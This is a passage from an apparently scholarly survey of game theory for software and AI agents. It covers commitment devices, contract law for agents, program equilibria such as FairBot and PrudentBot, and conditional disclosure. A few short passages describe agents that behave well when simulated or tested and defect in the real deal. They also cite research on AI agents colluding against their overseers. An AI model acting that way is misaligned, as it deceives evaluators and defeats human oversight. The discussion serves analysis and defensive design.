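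In a large population, a rare strategy has a better than random chance of taking over if its payoff against its own kind, plus twice its payoff against the current majority, exceeds a corresponding sum. That sum is the majority's payoff against the newcomer plus twice its payoff against its own kind. Two committers get an average of 1 − ε/2 each, since only one has to pay for the proposal. A committer that meets a defector gets −ε. Committers can therefore displace defectors when

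(1 − ε/2) − 2ε > 0, or ε < 0.4.

Against fake committers, the condition is

(1 − ε/2) + 2(δ − 1 − ε) > 2 − δ, or δ > 1 + 5ε/6.

The compensation must therefore be slightly larger than the gain of 1 from cheating, so that the committer also recovers its set-up cost. This condition is almost the same as the one in the contract between A and B.

With 100 agents, a set-up cost of 0.05 and compensation of 4, the population consisted entirely of committers 77 per cent of the time and entirely of defectors 19 per cent of the time. Cooperators can slowly replace committers because they avoid the set-up cost by waiting for others to propose. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, and committers later displace the defectors. In simulations, committers remained the most common type even when agents switched strategy at random up to 10 per cent of the time.

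With compensation, a committer also has no reason to leave enforcement to others, as it might under punishment, because it receives money when it meets a cheat. But the model assumes that cheats pay, and includes the cost of making them pay only as part of ε.

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) extended the approach to agents that want to coordinate but disagree about who should get the better role. For example, two firms may do best by adopting different technologies, even though one technology is more profitable. Suppose the more profitable technology brings 5, the other brings 1, and proposing an agreement costs 0.2. If the proposer takes the better technology, it can pay its partner 1.9, which leaves both with 2.9. Ogbo and colleagues found that the value of such agreements depends heavily on how they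 divide the gains and on how much the firms lose by competing directly.

### Who owes the money?

In these models, the agent that breaks a promise also pays for it. Under present law, however, a program is not a legal person, so it cannot own money or be sued. Its principal is the party to the contract.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract with each other even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. Under its official commentary, a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake.

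UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The other party may not rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the person did not expect it. Like the American act, the model law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

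A surprise of this kind led to a court case in Singapore. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused trading programs to swap two currencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Because the programs had no knowledge in the legal sense, the court considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known.

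Courts commonly award enough damages to put the victim where it would have been if the other party had kept its promise. In the running game, B's lone defection leaves A with 0 instead of 2, so B would owe 2. This exceeds B's gain of 1, but it deters B only if A can prove a breach more than half the time. The agents could agree on a larger sum in advance, but American courts will not enforce one that is unreasonably large in relation to the loss. If A can prove only one breach in ten, the payment must exceed 10 to deter B, and a court might well refuse to enforce it as a penalty because A lost only 2.

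In *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, Letia and Groza apply contract law to software agents and point out that a promise to give something for nothing is normally unenforceable, because the law expects each side to give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Jackson and Wilkie note that an agent's promise to pay if it defects might fail for the same reason. A recipient that has acted on such a promise may still recover what it lost by doing so, if the other side could have foreseen that it would act on the promise. Letia and Groza therefore suggest that if an agent relies on a supplier's promise when it promises goods to a customer, it should notify the supplier.

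### When the penalty reaches the agent's choices

Damages compensate the victim whether or not they change the agent's behaviour, but they deter the agent only if its choices respond to its principal's loss. Let *w* be the weight the agent gives this loss when choosing actions. If *w* is 0, no penalty deters the agent. In the running game, a penalty of 2 that is certain to be imposed deters a breach only if 2*w* > 1, or *w* > 0.5.

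Suppose a purchasing program learns to minimise the price of each order. It cancels an order to save 10, and some months later the company pays 30 in damages. The company has lost 20, but the program's score has improved by 10, so further training may make it cancel more often. The company has a reason to correct this, but it must first connect the damages to the cancellations. Until it does, damages can at best compensate the program's trading partners for cancellations, not prevent them.

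The agents that Christoffersen and colleagues trained responded to payments because the payments were part of the reward they learned from. In the model by Han and colleagues, strategies that incur penalties become less common because fewer agents copy them, although the agents themselves do not weigh the penalties. A principal can similarly include expected damages in a program's objective, or replace programs that cost it too much. Replacement is slower and requires a record of which program caused which loss.

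### Should agents hold assets and be sued?

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

One argument for such a status is Schelling's point that corporations can borrow and trade more easily because others can sue them. An agent with its own assets could offer the same assurance. A trading partner could check what the agent owned without identifying its principal, who might be anonymous or in another country. The principal would also know the most it could lose, and might then allow deals it would otherwise forbid.

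The limit on the principal's loss also raises the main objection. Suppose a principal gives its agent 20, and the agent can gain 50 for the principal through a breach that costs the other side 100. If the victim can claim only the agent's assets, the principal comes out 30 ahead and the victim is left 80 short. The principal could do even better by withdrawing the 20 before the breach, and could then start again with a new agent. Legislators could require minimum capital or insurance, but an insurer would need a way to judge how likely each agent was to break its promises.

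Owning assets would not by itself give the agent a reason to behave. The agent would protect them only if its objective gave them some value or if it needed them for later tasks.

A deposit for each deal provides much of the same security without changing the agent's legal status. The principal supplies the money, a third party holds it, and the trading partner can check the amount before signing. If the deposit is too small, the partner can still sue the principal for the rest. The argument for suing agents directly is therefore strongest when nobody can find the principal, but then somebody else would have to keep the agent's money where the partner could collect it.

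## Commitments that depend on the other agent's program

Deposits and damages make a promise binding by raising the cost of a breach. Two agents can also cooperate in a single dilemma without changing the payoffs, if each can make its action depend on how the other has bound itself. One way is to use a mediator, a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it, following a rule it publishes in advance. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such mediators in 2006.

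### A mediator that acts for both agents

In the running dilemma, suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate. If only one delegates, it will defect on that agent's behalf. Nobody has to delegate, and the mediator cannot fine or restrain an agent that chooses for itself. Each agent now has three options:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
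|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. In the other two columns, A gets the same payoff from either choice. So whatever B does, A does at least as well by delegating as by defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but either agent can switch to delegating without risking a lower payoff.

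With more than two agents, a group might gain by deserting the mediator together even if no agent would gain by deserting alone. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues credit Monderer and Tennenholtz with a way to protect cooperation against such groups.

Both agents have to trust the mediator to identify who has delegated and to follow its rule. If B could bribe the mediator's operator to have it cooperate on A's behalf while B defected, B would get 3 instead of 2, so it would pay up to 1.

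### Programs that recognise their own copies

The agents can do without a mediator if each principal submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. The principals then play a new game in which each chooses a program, and a Nash equilibrium of that game is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, with this program as his example for the dilemma:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

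If both principals submit this program, both programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If A's principal submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither principal gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) recounts that R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described the same program in the 1980s.

A program cannot include a quotation of its whole text, because the quotation would have to include another quotation, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this problem with a quine, a program that contains instructions for rebuilding its own text.

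The equilibrium is easy to upset. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two versions that differ only in a comment, which does not affect what a program does. Because the texts differ, both versions defect. The principals must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand, and if one later corrects a spelling mistake, cooperation ends until the other makes the same correction.

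A principal could instead give its program a list of acceptable partners. But someone has to choose the listed programs in advance, and adding a name changes the program's own text, which may then no longer match its entry in other programs' lists. Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that could determine for itself whether an unfamiliar program would cooperate.

### Programs that look for a proof

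A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms can also be used to prove statements about what programs do.

If everything that arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A principal facing FairBot can therefore get at most 2, and gets 2 only if its own program cooperates. If A's and B's programs are both FairBot, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this.

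Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. It applies to any statement S for which arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". In that case, the theorem states, arithmetic can also prove S itself. Let S be "A's program and B's program both cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. It contains all that is necessary to prove that A's program cooperates and that B's does.
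2. A's program looks for a proof that B's program cooperates. It finds one, so it cooperates. B's program does the same.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the text of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove this conditional statement.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove S.
5. Since the proof exists, both programs find what they are looking for and cooperate.

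Step 4 may seem unjustified, since nobody has shown that S has a proof, only what would follow if it had one. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then S is true". L can refer to itself by the same technique that a quine uses.

Suppose L has a proof. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "L has a proof". Combined with L, this gives a proof of S, and by the theorem's assumption S is then true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and since L has a proof, S is true. Arithmetic can carry out every step of this reasoning, so it can prove S.

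The same argument does not lead to mutual defection. A proof that both programs defect would not make either of them defect, because a FairBot responds only to proofs of cooperation.

FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can also cooperate when they use different systems of axioms, provided that these systems have enough in common.

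### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everyone fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

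The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. But if arithmetic contained a contradiction, every statement would have a proof, including that one. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must therefore rule out a contradiction, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, with a contradiction in the place of S. So PrudentBot adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom for the second test.

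A real program cannot search infinitely many proofs, so DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols and defects if none shows that the other program will cooperate. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. But searching every proof of a useful length would take far too much computation, so researchers reason about what such programs would do instead of running them.

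### Programs that simulate each other

Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it. A's program could run B's program and copy what it does. But if B's program does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2018) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a small change. His program cooperates with probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

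When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance *e* of being the last, so the average number of levels, counting the first run, is 1/*e*, or 10 when *e* = 0.1. The program at the last level cooperates and each program above imitates the one below it, so two copies always cooperate.

Now suppose A's principal submits a program that cooperates with probability *p* when it meets Oesterheld's. B's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and A's expected payoff works out at

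1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

If *e* is below 1/2, A's payoff rises with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. If A always defects, it gets 1 + 2*e*, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

| *e* | Average number of levels | A's payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |

A smaller *e* makes defection less attractive but requires more computation.

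Oesterheld compares his program with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In his program, levels of simulation take the place of rounds. Each level leads to another with probability 1 − *e*, which must be at least 1/2, the same threshold as for punishment in the repeated dilemma.

The next table gives each program's payoff against four opponents, with *e* = 0.1 for the simulating program:

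| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact copy | Copy with an altered comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz's program** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

Oesterheld's program loses a little to a constant defector because it sometimes cooperates without checking. In return, it can deal with programs too complicated to prove anything about. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it can also cooperate with a proof-based program, and that the two form an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

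The method assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If A's program could detect that it was being simulated, it could cooperate whenever B's program simulated it and then defect in the real game.

### When there are three players

Simulation becomes harder with a third player. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *e*, every run starts an average of 2(1 − *e*) further simulations. With *e* = 0.1, the average is 1.8, so the simulations can multiply forever. A program could instead simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which this fails.

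In one three-player game, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If both cooperate, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 from it, which is still more than 6. To deter player 2, player 3 must also defect, which, combined with player 1's penalty, reduces player 2's payoff to 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2, and so cannot tell whom to punish.

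Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players in each earlier round by giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Each simulation has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the program that started it, so the process ends. The program also has access to the whole history of play, including who defected first.

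With the shared sequence, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared sequence, no program based on simulation can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

Commitment devices other than programs can also respond to each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a divorce negotiation, which they treat as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore never worse than any other choice. The same is true of delegating to the mediator,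 but here no third party acts for both sides.

Commitments that refer to each other can easily contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it selects. For example, each shop could post a price and a rule for responding to the other's *posted* price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

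"A Commitment Folk Theorem" (Kalai et al., 2010) studies devices that commit a player to a strategy that depends on the other player's device. It proves that in any two-player game, a suitable set of these devices can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The folk theorem for repeated games covers the same range of payoffs, but here the players need to meet only once. Committing is voluntary, since either player can decline and play the original game.

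In the dilemma, the devices can therefore sustain unequal deals as well as full cooperation. Suppose the agents want a lottery in which both cooperate with probability two-thirds and B alone defects with probability one-third. Each principal could include a randomly chosen 0, 1 or 2 in its device, and B would defect if the two numbers added up to 0 or 3. As long as one principal chooses at random, the other cannot change the odds. Kalai and colleagues rely on lotteries of this kind.

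Conditional devices can also succeed where Jackson and Wilkie's one-sided promises of payment failed. If both players in their contribution game submit copies of Tennenholtz's program, with contributing in place of cooperating, both contribute and get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program contributes nothing, and the player who deviated gets at most 0.

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this one does not predict which deal the players will reach. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes raised another objection in *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012). According to DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), the objection is that the theorem's devices cooperate only with the particular devices in the equilibrium, so they cannot cope with new ones. Using a device that does the same thing under another name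 counts as a breach.

This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a guide for agents from different makers, who may never have agreed on a set of devices. FairBot and Oesterheld's program largely answer it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they respond to what the other program does. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's approach to programs that also conditionally reveal private information.

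### Checking the outcomes by machine

It is easy to make mistakes when working out what proof-based programs will do to each other, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Because Lean checks the proofs, the results do not depend on trusting those agents, though people still have to make sure that the definitions express what they intended.

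One result about DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, settles a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects, and swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout its text gives the text of DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues set up their axioms so that the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length.

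Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. The exchange turns it into a proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot finds that proof, since both programs search up to the same length, and defects. This contradicts DupocBot's proof, which must be correct because the axioms prove only true statements. DupocBot therefore finds no proof and defects. By the same symmetry, CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates. In the running example, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

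CupodBot also does badly against a copy of itself. Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots, but with cooperation and defection swapped, so both programs find proofs of defection, defect, and get 1 each. A program that requires evidence to cooperate can therefore achieve more cooperation than one that requires evidence to defect.

Some outcomes are still unknown because it can be hard to prove that a search will fail. Suppose a program cooperates only because it has searched all proofs of up to *k* symbols and found nothing. To cooperate with it, DupocBot must prove in at most *k* symbols that the search fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an unsolved problem about how many symbols it takes to prove that no short proof of a contradiction exists.

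PrudentBot has this difficulty when both its tests use the same limit. Two copies cooperate if the short proofs exist and defect otherwise. Its good results with unlimited proofs may therefore not hold for a program that someone could run.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs principals would choose from a set of eight. In their dilemma, mutual defection yields 0, a lone cooperator gets −1, and the other payoffs are the same as here. Some equilibria led to full cooperation, some to mutual defection, and one to cooperation about 61 per cent of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each principal chose DupocBot at least one time in nine.

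The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. All of these populations ended in full cooperation when they assumed that the short proofs do not exist, and about 96 per cent did when they assumed that the proofs do exist. However, the programs could read each other completely, and the results depend on which programs the researchers included.

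### Seeing only part of the other program

An agent usually knows less than this about its partner. It may know which company made the partner, or how the partner answered some test questions. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a single number that measures how much the two programs differ. Duclaux and colleagues consider a broader range of cases, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives probabilities about its opponent, for example a 70 per cent chance that the opponent is DupocBot and a 30 per cent chance that it always defects.

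In their experiments, each program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 70 per cent, DupocBot would cooperate in this example. It could then lose to a defector, which cannot happen when it reads the opponent's actual code.

The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removed. One type of signal reflected how similarly the programs behaved. With this signal and a threshold of 80 per cent, full cooperation was not an equilibrium when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent it was an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a signal that removed 14 per cent was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

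These figures apply only to the same eight simple programs. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about AI agents that collude against the people overseeing them, and in that setting a designer might want to keep the signals *below* such thresholds.

### Changes that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general result about when a signal is useless. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that gives the opponent the same signal but takes any action the player chooses. This must be possible whatever program the player starts with and whatever signal it receives about its opponent.

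If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. An equilibrium is pure if the players do not choose their programs or actions at random.

Suppose A and B have submitted programs that both cooperate in the dilemma, and A's principal then replaces its program with one that defects but looks the same to B's program. B's program receives the same signal, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any pair of actions from which one player would gain by deviating alone. Every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game can still be reached, because the principals can submit programs that ignore the signal and take the equilibrium actions. In the dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

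Even imperfect detection can change this. Suppose B's program detects A's replacement with probability *q* and defects when it does. A then expects 3 − 2*q* from the replacement, so cooperation is still worthwhile for A if *q* is at least 1/2. False alarms raise this threshold. If each program also wrongly defects against an honest partner 10 per cent of the time, honest agents get 1.9 on average, and *q* must be at least 0.55.

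### Networks that others can read but not understand

Unlike the short programs above, a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set by training. Its principal can publish them all, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that the weights mean little to another agent, partly because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

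Exact matching is still possible if the weights are published. Two principals could agree to use the same network and have a program compare the weights one by one, which would detect any replacement. But the program would also flag a harmless round of further training, and if it cannot interpret the weights, it cannot distinguish that change from one that makes the network defect. It must then either reject every change, which is the weakness of Tennenholtz's program, or accept some changes based on other evidence.

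That evidence might come from tests. Suppose B's program cooperates with any network that has behaved well on a set of trial deals. If A's principal can train a network that passes these trials and then defects in the real deal, A's principal can deviate undetectably, even though anyone can download the weights. If B's principal can do the same, the theorem implies mutual defection. Commitment therefore depends on whether the other side can distinguish a network that will keep its promise from one that will not, and publishing the weights does not guarantee that it can.

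Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter a breach only if the agent cannot distinguish them from the real interaction. Oesterheld's program meets this condition in theory, because it gives the other program exactly the same input as the real game would. In practice, a network might pick up other clues, such as the date or whether a payment has arrived, so whoever runs the simulation would have to reproduce those too.

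Duclaux and colleagues expect better methods of interpreting networks to identify internal features on which other agents could base their decisions. Lin and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of interpreting networks by having agents act through readable programs, which language models can write and interpret. A principal that submits such a program binds itself only if the program, rather than the network that wrote it, makes the final choice. The other side also needs proof that the program it has read is the one running.

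## Disclosing private information on condition

Two programs that read each other's code can settle what each will do, but they may still miss a good deal because one has information the other lacks. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended conditional commitments to cover disclosure as well as actions. These commitments help when an agent could prove its private information but would be worse off for doing so.

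### Why silence can give an agent away

An agent that can prove what it knows often doesn't need such a device. Suppose a seller's data set is worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 to a buyer, with equal probability. Only the seller knows the value, but it can show the buyer a test report that it cannot fake. The buyer pays whatever it expects the data to be worth.

If no seller showed its report, the buyer would pay the average value, 60, so sellers with data worth 80 or 100 would show theirs. The buyer would then expect only 40 from a silent seller, so a seller with data worth 60 would disclose too. That would lower the average among silent sellers to 30, and a seller with data worth 40 would also disclose. A buyer that sees no report can therefore conclude that the data are worth 20.

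Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. It works here because showing the report costs nothing, the buyer knows that the seller has one, and every seller wants its data to seem as valuable as possible.

If showing the report costs 15, unraveling stops early. A seller with data worth 40 would keep 25 after disclosing, but gets 30 by staying silent along with sellers whose data are worth 20. Unraveling also stops early if the buyer is unsure whether a seller has a report. If half of all sellers have none, regardless of what their data are worth, the buyer pays a silent seller about 51, so sellers that could prove a value of 20 or 40 stay silent too.

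A buyer may also wonder how many tests the seller ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and disclose only the results it likes. If selective disclosure could benefit the sender, and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to running only the first experiment.

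### A war that inspection could prevent

Disclosure can also fail because the proof reveals too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). Countries A and B are close to war over a territory worth 1. A offers B a share, and if B refuses, they fight and the winner takes the whole territory.

Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and B wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. B's expected payoff from war is therefore 0.5 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Only B knows whether its army is strong, and A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is.

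A could offer 0.5, which B would accept in either case, leaving A with 0.5. If A offers 0.2, only a weak B accepts. A then keeps 0.8 if B is weak and expects 0.3 from war if B is strong, for an average of 0.7. So A makes the low offer, and a strong B goes to war. In general, A takes this risk when its estimate of the chance that B is strong is below

(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>),

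where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> are a strong and a weak B's chances of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war. With these numbers, the limit is 0.6.

The war wastes 0.2. A and a strong B would both prefer any settlement that gives B between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This fits the argument in *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. B cannot get one just by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say so too.

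B could invite A's inspectors to look at its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. A knows only that the weak point is equally likely to be in the north or the south. If A makes a sneak attack in the right place, it gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2. If A attacks in the wrong place, it loses 0.15, so it would not attack on a guess. After an inspection, A would offer a strong B 0.5 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. A weak B would also lose 0.2 by disclosing. Since B refuses inspection whether it is strong or weak, A learns nothing about B's army from the refusal.

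Without the weak point, a strong B would lose nothing by inviting inspectors, and would gain if A offered it even slightly more than 0.5. A could then infer that any B that refused inspection was weak. In an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton add that the problem would also disappear if B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. They suggest that AI agents may face the same difficulty if they can prove a single fact only by sharing all their source code or neural network weights.

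They also cite a general condition found by Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet. It can be pictured as a diagram with an arrow from each type to every type it would like others to mistake it for. If the arrows never form a loop, the agents will disclose everything. In the data example, all the arrows point towards higher values, so there is no loop. In the war example, a country whose weak point is in the north would like A to believe the weak point is in the south, and vice versa, so the arrows form a loop.

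### How the device works

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B lets the inspectors in only if A has already bound itself to a fair offer and to leaving the weak point alone. Each side submits a device that fixes both what it discloses and what it does. Suppose the terms are that B gets a share equal to its chance of winning and that A does not attack. The devices then work as follows:

1. Each device reads the other side's device and checks whether it is the one that the terms specify.
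2. If both are, B's device admits the inspectors. A's device offers 0.6 if they find a strong army and 0.3 if they find a weak one, and B's device accepts.
3. If A has submitted anything else, B's device keeps the inspectors out and rejects every offer, so the countries fight.
4. If B has submitted anything else, A's device offers it nothing.

Neither side gains by switching to another device. If B switched, it would have to fight, and would expect 0.5 instead of 0.6 if strong, or 0.2 instead of 0.3 if weak. If A switched, it would expect 0.3 from fighting a strong B and 0.6 from fighting a weak one, for an average of 0.54 instead of 0.64.

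Each device responds to the other device, as in the commitment games of Kalai and colleagues, so neither side has to wait for the other to disclose or make an offer.

| | If B is strong: A, B | If B is weak: A, B | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 0.3, 0.5 (war) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 |
| **Disclosure without conditions** | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0 | 0.84 |
| **Conditional, B gets its chance of winning** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.64 |
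| **Conditional, B gets 0.02 more than from war** | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.72 |

Under terms that give B a share equal to its chance of winning, A does worse than it would if neither side had a device. A accepts these terms only because B's device would otherwise start a war. Refusing to commit doesn't help A, because B's device treats a refusal like any other breach. Terms that give B only 0.02 more than it expects from war would leave both sides better off than they were without devices, but the devices can enforce either deal.

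### Which deals the devices can sustain

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers any number of agents. It uses two definitions, both about what an agent expects when it knows its own type but not the types of the others.

A set of payoffs is *feasible* if some joint plan produces it. The plan may depend on every agent's true type and on a lottery whose result all agents can see.

A set of payoffs is *interim individually rational* if, for each agent, the others have a punishment that holds every type of that agent to no more than the payoffs give it. In symbols, for each agent *j* there must be a punishment τ such that

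*x<sub>j</sub>*(*t<sub>j</sub>*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u<sub>j</sub>*(*t*, *a*, τ)] for every type *t<sub>j</sub>*.

Here *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t<sub>j</sub>*) is the payoff the deal gives type *t<sub>j</sub>*, *a* is *j*'s best response to the punishment, and E is the average over the others' types. The punishment may depend on the punishers' types but not on *t<sub>j</sub>*. In the war example, offering nothing is such a punishment, since it limits B's payoff to 0.5 if B is strong and 0.2 if B is weak.

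The theorem states that agents with these devices can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. To prove that agents can reach all these payoffs, DiGiovanni and Clifton have every agent submit a device like those in the war example. If all do so, the devices disclose their agents' types to one another so that they can carry out the plan. If one agent submits something else, the other devices share their agents' types among themselves, withhold them from the deviator and punish it. By the second definition, the deviator gets no more than the deal would have given it.

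The agents can reach only payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. No plan can produce infeasible payoffs. If payoffs are not interim individually rational, then whatever the others' devices do, some type of some agent could get more by ignoring the deal and choosing its best action.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) had proved a similar result for devices that can bind an agent's actions but cannot prove its type. With such devices, the payoffs must also be incentive compatible, because an agent can submit the device that another type would have submitted. A weak B would pose as a strong one to get 0.6 instead of 0.3. Any deal that always prevented both war and attack would therefore have to give a weak B as much as a strong one. If a strong B insisted on the 0.5 it expects from war, A would keep at most 0.5, but it could expect 0.7 by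 making the low offer and risking war.

### Trading on true values

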